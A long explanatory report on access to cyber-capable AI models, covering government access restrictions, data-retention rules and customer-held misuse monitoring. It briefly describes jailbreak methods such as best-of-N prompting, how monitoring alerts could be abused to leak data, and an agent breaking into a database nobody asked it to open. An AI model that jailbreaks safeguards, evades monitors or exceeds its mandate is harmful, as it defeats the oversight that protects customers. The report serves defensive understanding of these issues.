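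Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so some defenders on the public version faced more refusals even after access returned.

Part of the trouble was that the two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone else could find it. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. A scale like this would give officials a reason to act on some jailbreaks and leave others to the vendor.

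Anthropic doesn't oppose government power to block a dangerous release, but it wants the process to be set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports a different objection from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who warned that restricting access to American models could undercut Trump's own strategy for winning the global AI race.

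### Government approval after June

The government has kept a role in choosing who gets new models, though the size of that role is unclear. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that a programme called Gold Eagle would require officials to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* cited an official who insisted that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

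The major developers agreed to the voluntary framework at the White House on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration didn't plan to publish it, so outsiders couldn't see which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Keeping the technical tests secret may be justified, because they could show attackers which abilities to look for. Hiding the rules for choosing partners is harder to justify, since a bank left off the list can't find out why.

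The framework also applies only to closed models, which their developers tightly control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). This limits what approved lists can achieve, since attackers can also use open-weight models. The government's role is clearer in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, where it has helped review applicants for the top tier since October.

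### Defenders outside the United States

Suppose a Dutch power company has passed all Anthropic's checks and uses Mythos 5 to examine the software that runs its network. On 12 June it loses access to the model because of a foreign government's order, although nothing about its own security or conduct has changed. The list of 26 June covers American organisations, so the company can't get onto it and has to wait while Anthropic and US officials discuss its case.

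Signing up with OpenAI as well wouldn't fully protect the company, because OpenAI is subject to the same government. From 26 June to 8 July, both vendors' newest cyber-capable models were restricted in some way. The company's contract with Anthropic is unlikely to help either, since a vendor can't promise to supply something its government has forbidden.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that losing access threatens national security as well as business continuity. Attackers are gaining from AI, so defenders increasingly need it too, and a country that loses access falls behind its adversaries. Its companies may also become less productive than foreign competitors that still have the models. The risk will probably remain whoever is in power in Washington, because a later administration could use the same legal authority. Woodward and Rogoyski add that China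 could also restrict its companies' future models.

The June outage probably did limited harm. Customers had had access to the two models for only three days, and older ones were still available. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves call the danger "prospective rather than immediate", since attackers still get in mostly through basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. An outage during a major attack would be much more serious, especially for a security team that depended on the model and had no other way to do its work.

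Foreign governments quickly noticed the danger. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that "tech sovereignty", or relying less on American companies, was a prominent theme at the June summit of the G7 group of large economies. The French president warned publicly that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

Few countries can afford the obvious solution of building their own models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times a year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for such systems. They compare this with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite its long alliance with Washington. A European equivalent for AI would need rebuilding almost continuously, because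 a leading model can fall behind within months, whereas a navigation satellite stays useful for years.

The paper therefore recommends combining several partial protections. Governments could negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers in their own countries, keep open-weight models in reserve, and share the cost of computing with their neighbours. They should also train specialists and keep improving ordinary security. Local computers wouldn't be enough on their own, because using an American vendor's model abroad could still require an American licence.

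A negotiated guarantee would help the Dutch company most directly. For instance, the United States might agree to give notice before cutting off a hospital or power company in an allied country, or to let it finish urgent repairs first. But allies would have to trust the United States to honour the guarantee in an emergency, when they would need it most. Open-weight models are a more dependable backup because nobody can withdraw a copy that a defender already has, although they have been weaker than the best closed models at developing exploits.

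### Government testers

Governments also need access to strong models to test them. CAISI does this for the United States. It has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI's British counterpart, AISI, has usually tested models before release as well. It helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch.

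Testers need more access than ordinary customers do. If testers only see a model after its launch, attackers can look for the same weaknesses at the same time. Testers may also need a version without safeguards, like the one AISI used for its Astra tests. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, so that they can help developers find problems such as jailbreaks.

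AISI's work also matters outside Britain because it publishes many of its results, including those in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In June, Gizmodo reported doubts about whether CAISI would still be able to publish its findings. A foreign electricity company assessing a model's dangers may therefore learn more from the British testers than from the American ones.

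AISI was still able to test Mythos 5 in late July, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* shows. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. A US official told Politico that this was already the policy for every new frontier model. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reported that Anthropic then limited AISI's access to Mythos 5.1.

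The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This applies the head-start argument to countries, so that American defenders get access before allies. That argument is a weak reason to keep a model from professional testers, because they are few and their findings can make the model safer for Americans too. It is even weaker when the model is already on sale to the public.

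The restriction was brief. On 11 October, Britain's Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that companies could again give AISI early access, according to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. AISI has since published tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic released that model on 9 November, so AISI probably had it within about a month of the reversal.

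## Why vendors keep records of use, and for how long

Vetting, account security and government lists affect who can use a strong model. Vendors keep records of use, normally for 30 days, to see what people do once they have access.

### From request to deletion

Suppose an engineer at the booking-software company uses Mythos 5.2 on 1 December to test the flaw in its upload form. On Anthropic's standard terms, set out in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the trace goes through five stages:

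1. Safety classifiers check the exchange as it happens and can block it.
2. Anthropic stores the prompt and the response.
3. Automated systems analyse the stored record together with others, looking for patterns that one exchange wouldn't reveal.
4. If those systems flag the record as possibly harmful, one of a small group of approved reviewers may read it. A tamper-proof log notes every such access, and reviewers can't switch it off or edit it.
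5. On 31 December, Anthropic deletes the record automatically, unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read a stored conversation, so most records should expire without a person having seen them.

An agent leaves a much fuller record than a person asking questions. It has to include the result of each tool call in its next prompt to the model, so the stored prompts can include the files it opened, the servers' replies and the exploits it tried. They leave out anything that happened on the customer's machines but that the agent didn't send to the model.

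### Data that a product needs in order to work

Vendors also store data because some features can't work without it. OpenAI calls this data "application state" and treats it separately from its abuse monitoring logs. If the engineer uploads the clinic's form through OpenAI's file service, OpenAI's monitoring log may hold a record for up to 30 days. The file stays in the company's account until someone deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the company has set.

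Anthropic's *API and data retention* also lists retention periods that vary widely by feature. Batch processing, which queues many requests and returns the answers later, keeps data for 29 days. Anthropic keeps transcripts from agents it hosts until the customer deletes them. Claude Code session transcripts that administrators can retrieve through the Compliance API last six years by default.

A security team that worries only about the monitoring log could therefore overlook a much older copy of the same exploit. Zero data retention doesn't solve this by itself, because at both companies it doesn't cover many of the features that need storage. The team has to check each feature it uses and any outside tools its agent calls, since the owners of those tools set their own retention periods.

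### Why one request is not enough

A vendor that checked each exchange and then discarded it would not see misuse that builds up across conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software. In a later one, the same person asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A defender might ask either question, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

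Attackers can also use best-of-N jailbreaking, which means sending hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Each version may look unremarkable, but a vendor that has kept them can easily recognise hundreds of near-copies. According to Anthropic, espionage and extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests. Some attackers use several accounts, so the vendor may have to compare records across accounts.

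An example with invented numbers shows how much it helps to link events. Suppose one account in 10,000 is malicious, and a malicious account is ten times as likely as an innocent one to produce a certain suspicious event, such as a request for help avoiding a security tool. Before any event, the odds that an account is malicious are 1 to 9,999. By Bayes' rule, each independent event of this kind multiplies those odds by ten.

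| Independent suspicious events | Odds (malicious to innocent) | Chance that the account is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 10 to 9,999 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100 to 9,999 | 1% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 9,999 | 9% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 9,999 | 50% |

After one event, the chance that the account is being misused is only 0.1%, so a vendor that banned it would nearly always be punishing an honest customer. After four events, the chance is about 50%, which justifies a closer look. A vendor that kept no records couldn't connect the four events and would put the chance at 0.1% each time.

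Using the same numbers, suppose 100 of a million accounts are malicious, and a monitoring system flags half of the malicious accounts and 5% of the innocent ones each week. In one week it flags 50 malicious accounts and about 50,000 innocent ones, far too many for people to review. Over four weeks, if the flags are independent, only about six malicious and six innocent accounts are flagged every time. A small team could review those twelve in a day but would miss the other 94 malicious accounts, so a real system has to weigh different patterns of evidence rather than require a flag every week.

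This calculation depends heavily on the alerts being independent. The booking company's agent might set off four alerts in one night by trying the same upload flaw four times, so all four would have the same innocent cause. If the first alert is ten times as likely to come from a malicious account as from a legitimate one, but each of the next three is only twice as likely, they multiply the odds by 80 instead of 10,000, and the chance that the account is malicious is about 0.8%. If the last three add no information, the chance stays at 0.1%.

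Exploit requests are also weak evidence of malice among approved security testers, because honest testers make them every day. If a malicious account is only 1.2 times as likely as an honest one to make such a request, four independent requests raise the chance that the account is malicious from 0.01% to about 0.02%. A vendor monitoring vetted customers needs other evidence, such as a login from an unfamiliar place or a sudden interest in a company that isn't the tester's client.

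A vendor could calculate all of these sums without keeping the customer's words, by storing a label for each event and adding up the labels. Anthropic keeps some labels even under ordinary zero data retention, where it retains the results of its safety classifiers but doesn't store prompts and responses. Full records have further uses, though. They can show that two accounts were attacking the same hospital, which a label such as "exploit request" can't. They also let the vendor run an improved classifier over last week's prompts. And a reviewer who wants to clear an innocent customer usually has to see what the customer asked.

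These are good reasons to keep some content for some time, but they don't explain why the period should be 30 days. The Stack quoted Anthropic's Sholto Douglas as writing in August that anomalies are much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour", which would support a shorter period. The cases in Anthropic's September misuse report support a longer one. A 30-day log would have held the full record of the criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks, but it would have begun to lose the earliest records of the hacker's month-long campaign by the end. If an attacker waits five weeks between steps, no two steps will be in the log together unless a classifier flags the earlier one.

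### OpenAI's four arrangements

By default, OpenAI keeps API monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Customers can apply for two stricter arrangements, Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention. OpenAI can also place particular customers under another arrangement, called Safety Retention.

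| Arrangement | Prompts and responses in the monitoring log | Data that features store |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Kept for up to 30 days, with exceptions | Whatever the feature needs |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Left out, with rare exceptions for images and files | Whatever the feature needs |
| Zero data retention | Left out, with the same exceptions | None for eligible features, but others may still store data |
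| Safety Retention | Kept, and open to human review, if classifiers flag a possible violation | No change |

Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention have the same effect on the monitoring log but differ in what the product itself stores. OpenAI's Responses API, which programs use to get answers from its models, normally stores each response for at least 30 days so that the customer can retrieve it. Zero data retention always turns this storage off, while under Modified Abuse Monitoring a programmer has to turn it off in the request. If the booking company's programmer forgot, OpenAI would have no copy of an exploit in its monitoring log but would still have one in the company's stored responses.

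Zero retention also has limits. Whatever arrangement the customer has, OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material, and keeps an image for manual review if a classifier detects any. It may also hold encrypted intermediate calculations on its own machines for up to 24 hours to answer repeated prompts faster. OpenAI's promise to keep customer content out of its logs doesn't cover labels derived from that content, such as classifier results, which it classes as metadata.

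Safety Retention lets OpenAI withdraw the stricter arrangements for particular models and customers when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI then keeps only what its classifiers flag. This intrudes less on customers than logging everyone's traffic, but it is worse at catching slow attacks. OpenAI first needs some reason to look at the customer, and it must give written notice in advance, which could warn a dishonest customer. An attack of harmless-looking requests might also leave nothing in the log, because no classifier would have flagged them.

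### Anthropic's rule for covered models

Anthropic's strictest rule applies to certain models rather than to customers under suspicion. On 9 June, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began requiring that all prompts and responses be kept for 30 days for what it calls covered models. These are models capable enough to trigger extra rules on data retention and access. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

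The rule changed nothing for consumers or for organisations without zero data retention. An organisation with zero data retention can turn on 30-day storage in one workspace and use covered models there without changing its other workspaces. Anthropic's system rejects requests to Fable 5 from a workspace without storage and returns an error, so a company can't start leaving records by accident.

Anthropic's descriptions of the retention period differ slightly. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives 30 days, while *Covered Models* gives "at least 30 days", followed by automatic deletion. The difference could matter to a bank that has promised its clients to delete their data by a fixed date, because "at least 30 days" sets no upper limit.

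Anthropic can keep flagged records for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. A security team's ordinary work looks a lot like an attack, so its records are probably more likely than most to be flagged, and may be kept for more than 30 days.

The customer's choice of cloud also affects who holds the records:

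| Where the customer gets Fable | Who handles the stored records |
|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic, or through Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon Web Services (AWS) |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Google, with analysis by Anthropic too |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, as the data processor |

The arrangement on Bedrock has changed since June. At launch, AWS warned customers that their data would leave its security boundary and go to Anthropic. AWS's *Data retention* now describes the data-sharing setting as a legacy setting that shares nothing. AWS keeps the records in its own systems for up to 30 days, and its own staff do any human review. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, they review only traffic that a classifier has flagged.

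It is less clear whether Anthropic has access to records kept on Google's platform. Anthropic tells customers there that the records stay in Google's environment, but Google Cloud says customers must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's automated tools examine the records inside Google's systems. Google also doesn't encrypt these records with customer-managed keys, so customers can't block Google's access by withdrawing a key.

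Cloud providers can keep different records even for the same model. Google logs all prompts and responses for OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. For OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that classifiers flag. A company concerned about records of its use should compare cloud providers as well as AI vendors.

### The backlash

Customers objected at once. On 10 June, Reuters cited a report in The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new requirement. Microsoft was worried about customer data and confidential information. Windows Central added that a flagged record might expose such information to a rival company during an investigation. Microsoft had been a launch partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so it was hardly hostile to the company in general.

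The problem for many companies was that Anthropic had changed terms they had already negotiated. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Companies could keep those agreements for older models only if they gave up the new ones.

Bedrock's customers also complained about having to share data with Anthropic, as many had chosen the service because AWS kept their data away from the companies that made the models. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the new models accepted only one retention setting, which shared data with Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that Bedrock had lost its neutrality and become a mere "passthrough". AWS's later change addresses this complaint, but not the broader one about keeping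 records at all.

In a risk report quoted by Axios in August, Anthropic called the rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular" and said it could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow. It kept the rule because it considered stored records essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span many requests. Companies rarely volunteer policies that they expect to drive customers away, which suggests that Anthropic believes this argument, though the argument may still be wrong.

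In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gave two more reasons for keeping records. Some attackers had stolen business customers' credentials, and such theft is hard to spot without watching for abnormal traffic. Models can also misbehave without any attacker. Anthropic wrote of "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse, but it did not say how many cases only stored records had revealed, so outsiders can't tell how much keeping records for 30 days improves safety. Anthropic denied that it wanted the data for training.

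The same announcement explained why regulated companies found the rule so hard to accept. A company that lets a new vendor hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite its contracts. Laws and professional duties may also bar Anthropic's reviewers from seeing privileged legal documents or reports on the safety of medicines. These objections would apply however good Anthropic's security was.

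Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can keep monitoring records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* described the system as a response to customers' pushback. It isn't generally available yet, so Anthropic has offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable in the meantime, though live classifiers still check every request. Customers may use this arrangement only for internal applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. AWS says it runs until 31 December 2026 on Bedrock.

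### Why vetted customers get more monitoring

Anthropic lists its temporary offer for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but not for any version of Mythos. Zero data retention on Mythos needs Anthropic's express authorisation. Some members of the Cyber Verification Program have this exemption, which lets them use every model in the programme for internal work without storage, but new members can't count on getting it.

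For everyone else in the programme, retention is compulsory, even on models that don't normally require it. Google Cloud, for example, doesn't apply its full logging to Claude Opus in ordinary use, but does when a customer uses the model through the Cyber Verification Program. Cursor, which sells a coding tool built on several vendors' models, told customers in *Cyber Safeguards* that requests to the cyber-verified versions of earlier Opus models would go through with zero data retention turned off.

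Anthropic also makes access to the programme depend on whether it can monitor use. Members on Google's Agent Platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic. AWS doesn't share records of use on Bedrock with Anthropic, so customers there can't use the programme until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards arrives.

Google treats its own models similarly. It may log a customer's prompts to ordinary models if its classifiers detect suspicious activity. It may log all prompts and responses for the cyber-permissive version of Gemini 4 Argon for up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment. Google staff can't read those logs if the customer has a Cloud Master Agreement, a negotiated contract typical of large companies. Customers on Google's standard online terms don't get that protection, so a small security firm may have less privacy than a bank using the same model.

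Daybreak customers who want zero data retention must request it from OpenAI separately for the specific API organisation and endpoint (the service their programs call). OpenAI advises customers who need it to confirm the terms before they start work. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber projects with zero data retention must also set up Private Safety Processing, which runs automated monitoring on records kept in storage the customer controls.

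So the customers who face the fewest refusals often accept the most monitoring. This exchange is reasonable because the model blocks less of what a thief or a dishonest employee might try, but these customers also have the most sensitive records of use.

Record-keeping is hardest on penetration testers. Suppose a clinic's contract forbids its tester to share details of the network with anyone else. If the vendor won't exempt the tester from record-keeping, the tester can ask the clinic to agree to 30 days of storage, or use a model that keeps no records but refuses more of the work.

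## Monitoring records that the customer holds

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) now let some customers keep monitoring records in their own cloud storage. Software searches the records for signs of misuse, and the vendor's staff don't read them. This may soon give the penetration tester a better option than asking the clinic to accept 30 days of storage or putting up with more refusals.

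### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI used to check the requests of customers with zero data retention one at a time. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced PSP in August as a way to look at related requests together. Suppose the booking-software company has zero data retention on GPT-6 Cyber, for which OpenAI generally requires PSP. Its agent spends a night testing the flaw in the upload form:

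1. The model reads each request and answers it, and OpenAI's existing safety systems check each exchange separately.
2. OpenAI's software selects some exchanges for further monitoring. Where OpenAI stores the records itself, OpenAI says it may keep the exchanges that its systems flag and a sample of the rest. It probably selects them in much the same way when the customer stores them.
3. The selected records go into encrypted storage that the booking company controls.
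4. Automated systems examine related records together, looking for a pattern.
5. If they find one, OpenAI receives a safety signal, a short alert that gives only a category and a severity. The booking company receives the full alert.
6. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The company can look up the records behind the alert and may choose to share some of them with OpenAI.

Customers have to keep each record long enough for the software to compare it with later ones. OpenAI keeps its ordinary monitoring logs for up to 30 days, which is probably a fair guide for customers too.

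The sample in the second step matters because some attacks consist entirely of requests that look harmless. Suppose the software keeps a random 10% of unflagged requests. If an attacker needs only two such requests, there is a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) that the software keeps both. If an agent makes 40, the chance that it keeps at least two is about 92%. Sampling therefore works much better against an agent that makes many requests than against a patient person who makes few. A vendor could improve the odds by sampling whole sessions instead of single requests, but it would then store more of an honest customer's work.

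### When OpenAI stores the records

OpenAI also has a version, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing (formerly "Eyes Off"), in which it stores the records on its own infrastructure. The records stay encrypted, and OpenAI excludes them from human review unless the law requires it.

Customers don't always choose Private Retention. If a customer already has zero data retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI can give written notice that a particular model is no longer eligible for either, and then keep records under Private Retention. Unlike with Safety Retention, OpenAI doesn't need to be investigating or preventing a severe risk. The lower bar makes some sense, because OpenAI's staff normally can't read these records.

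It is less clear who holds the encryption keys. In August, OpenAI said it was developing a version in which customers would control the keys to records on its infrastructure, and its staff would have no copy. Its current terms say that the logs are encrypted but do not name the keyholder. This matters because of the exception for legal requirements. If only the customer can unlock the records, OpenAI would need the customer's help to comply with a court order for a person to read them. If OpenAI can unlock them alone, the customer is relying on OpenAI's policy rather than on encryption. A security team should ask who holds the keys before it accepts this version.

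### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic designed EFS to replace the 30-day store of prompts and responses that it requires for covered models. Anthropic describes a rolling window of activity, in which new records replace old ones. The customer can keep these records in its own cloud account. Automated systems search them for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked the customer's credentials.

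The monitoring can also detect when a model goes beyond its user's intentions, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. For instance, an agent might exploit a flaw to get into an internal database that nobody asked it to open.

When the software finds something, it creates an alert that Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can fetch the alert from storage or through an API, or send it to the system that collects the company's other security alerts. The team then reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*.

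EFS appears to keep a fuller record than PSP, because Anthropic describes keeping all traffic within a window, while OpenAI describes keeping flagged exchanges plus a sample. A full record makes a slow attack easier to reconstruct, but it costs more to store and leaves the customer with a larger collection of its own exploits to protect.

In its September announcement, Anthropic made three parts of EFS optional: the customer's own storage, the customer's own keys, and fully automated review. A clinic whose tester says it "uses EFS" should therefore ask which parts the tester has turned on. Pogorelec gave a stricter account of the later beta, reporting that nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations.

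Large companies strongly influenced the design. Anthropic says it worked with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reported that eight members of a financial-security group spent months on questions such as who would hold the keys and when a person might look at the data. The design suits organisations that already have cloud accounts, key-management systems and staff to investigate alerts.

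### How far the rollout has got

By early December, OpenAI's documentation for API customers listed both versions of PSP. Customers who want to hold the records have to set up their own storage and meet further technical and operational requirements. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, PSP doesn't cover ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions, so an individual with Daybreak Blue on a personal plan can't use PSP there.

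Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS to eligible customers on 23 November. The beta works on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry is due to follow. Customers can store the records with Amazon or Google.

The evidence suggests, but does not confirm, that the beta covers Mythos, a question that matters most to vetted customers. Anthropic let some vetted customers keep zero data retention on Mythos 5.2 only until customer-held monitoring was ready, which implies that it intended the new system for Mythos too. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) also names both models in its headline. But Anthropic's page on covered models mentions only the Fable models where it introduces EFS. A team that plans to use Mythos for a client's work should first get written confirmation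 that the beta covers it.

Customers with the temporary exemption on Fable will have more monitoring under EFS than they have now. On Bedrock, the exemption ends on 31 December, after which AWS will keep all traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. AWS says EFS is meant to let customers use their own keys and storage for those records. A customer that wants this in January should probably set it up in December.

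### The arrangements compared

In August, an analyst at Greyhound Research contrasted the two companies in a report by CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, the analyst said, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. EFS has since brought Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position. The main differences now are in who stores the records and what the vendor learns:

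| | PSP with the customer's storage | PSP with OpenAI's storage | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the records | The customer | OpenAI | The customer, if it chooses its own storage |
| Who holds the keys | Presumably the customer | The customer in the August plan; current terms don't specify | The customer, if it turns this on |
| What software reads them | OpenAI's safety systems | OpenAI's safety systems | Anthropic's safety systems, or the cloud provider's on Bedrock and Google-managed services |
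| What the vendor learns | A category and a severity | A category and a severity, unless the law requires human review | At least what the customer reports back |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| Who pays | Presumably the customer, for its own storage | OpenAI has announced no separate charge | The customer pays its cloud provider; Anthropic charges nothing |

OpenAI learns of every alert automatically, so it can act even if the customer does nothing. Anthropic's announcement says alerts go straight to the customer, but not whether Anthropic gets a copy. On Bedrock and on Google-managed services, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and keeps all the data in its own environment, so Anthropic may depend almost entirely on the customer's report.

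### Where software reads the content

Even when the customer stores the records, a readable copy of each prompt exists on the vendor's computers while the model is working, because the model has to process the prompt to answer it. In Pogorelec's account of EFS, Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy once the records have moved to the customer's storage. They therefore handle the content until then.

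The monitoring software has to read the records again later. On Bedrock, it does this inside AWS's environment. Anthropic warns customers who buy directly from it that cloud providers may charge for "egress", meaning data that leaves the customer's account, so the software may well copy their records elsewhere before reading them. OpenAI's August announcement says that content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, but it doesn't specify which machines decrypt it for monitoring.

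A customer also has to trust whoever can change the software. If a dishonest vendor employee or an intruder altered the monitoring program to copy each record it read, they would have the records even though the originals were still in the customer's storage, encrypted with the customer's keys.

Keeping alerts very short limits this danger, provided that the program can send nothing else out. Suppose an alert has 20 possible categories and five levels of severity. There are then 100 possible alerts, so each can carry at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information. An exploit of 10,000 characters takes up about 80,000 bits uncompressed, so a program would need about 12,000 misleading alerts to smuggle it out, which somebody would surely notice. The program could still leak a six-character password in eight alerts. The limit no longer applies if alerts can include free text or the program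 can open another connection to the internet.

### Customer-managed keys

A customer-managed key gives the customer some control over when software can read stored data. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* explains the usual method as it applies to data that OpenAI's products store, such as saved responses. The FAQ's description isn't specific to PSP, but the same method could protect monitoring records.

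The customer keeps a master key in its own key-management service, and OpenAI never sees it. OpenAI encrypts the data with a second key, called a data key. The customer's service encrypts the data key with the master key, and OpenAI stores the encrypted data key next to the data. To read the data, OpenAI's software has the customer's service decrypt the data key, then uses that key to decrypt the data.

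The customer can refuse requests like this and log every one. A sudden burst of requests at three in the morning might mean that someone is copying the whole store. If the customer withdraws permission altogether, anyone who later steals the encrypted files won't be able to read them.

But the customer's service can't control what happens to the data once the software has decrypted it. A request to unlock a data key also doesn't show whether the software is looking for misuse or copying an exploit. OpenAI argued in August that its staff couldn't read customers' content because they had no copy of the keys. The argument works only if staff also can't alter or watch the software that uses the keys.

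### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing protects data while software is using it. A special processor runs a program in a sealed area of memory and encrypts whatever the program puts there. The machine's owner can switch the program off, but can't normally look inside the sealed area, even with full control of the operating system.

The customer still needs to know which program is in the sealed area. Remote attestation provides evidence of this from a distance:

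1. The processor computes a cryptographic hash of the program as it loads. Changing even one character of the program would produce a different hash.
2. The processor signs a statement containing the hash, with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for.
3. The customer's key-management service checks the signature and compares the hash with the one for a version that the customer has approved.
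4. If they match, the service releases the decryption key to that program alone.

With this arrangement, the dishonest employee's altered program would have the wrong hash, so it would never get the key. The customer would no longer have to trust everyone with access to the vendor's servers.

The customer would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from several such chips. A matching hash also shows only that the approved program is running. Someone still has to read the program's source code and confirm that it doesn't leak data. Few customers could do that themselves, but an independent auditor could do it for all of them.

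Updates are harder to handle because every change to the monitoring software produces a new hash, which the customer has to approve before the program can read anything. If OpenAI wrote a new detector for an attack already under way, a customer that took a week to review it would spend that week without the new detector, or without any monitoring if the old version stopped working. The customer could approve every update automatically, but it would then have to trust the vendor again.

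Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Anthropic's September one mentions confidential computing or attestation. The clearest sign of interest is *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds privacy technology. Tetali argues that these methods can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that customers could audit them. In the talk's abstract, Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges, and doesn't say that PSP uses either method.

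OpenAI refers customers to a technical whitepaper for more detail on PSP. A security team should check that whitepaper, and ask Anthropic, to find out where decryption happens and who must approve changes to the code. The Greyhound analyst expected verification to be the hard part of PSP, because the basic design is sound and security companies have worked with alerts derived from private data for decades. Until outsiders can check the software, a customer has the vendor's promise that its staff can't see the content, which is worth something but much weaker than proof.

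### False alarms and appeals

Honest security teams will set off many alerts. Suppose a testing firm has 20 testers who each trigger three false alarms a day, and each alarm takes ten minutes to clear. The firm then spends ten hours a day clearing them, which is more than a full-time job. Under Anthropic's ordinary terms, its own reviewers would do some of this work. As the Greyhound analyst put it, zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it.

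If the booking company has Daybreak Red, OpenAI would learn very little about it from an alert for "exploit development". A category such as "target outside the agreed test" would be more useful, but the software could assign it only if the company had honestly recorded the test's limits, for example in the agent's instructions.

OpenAI may restrict an account based on an alert, and the customer can then appeal by sharing some of its own records. The booking company might send the clinic's written permission and the part of the trace that shows which server the agent attacked. This is better than letting OpenAI read everything from the start, because the company chooses what to reveal and can remove patients' names and unrelated code.

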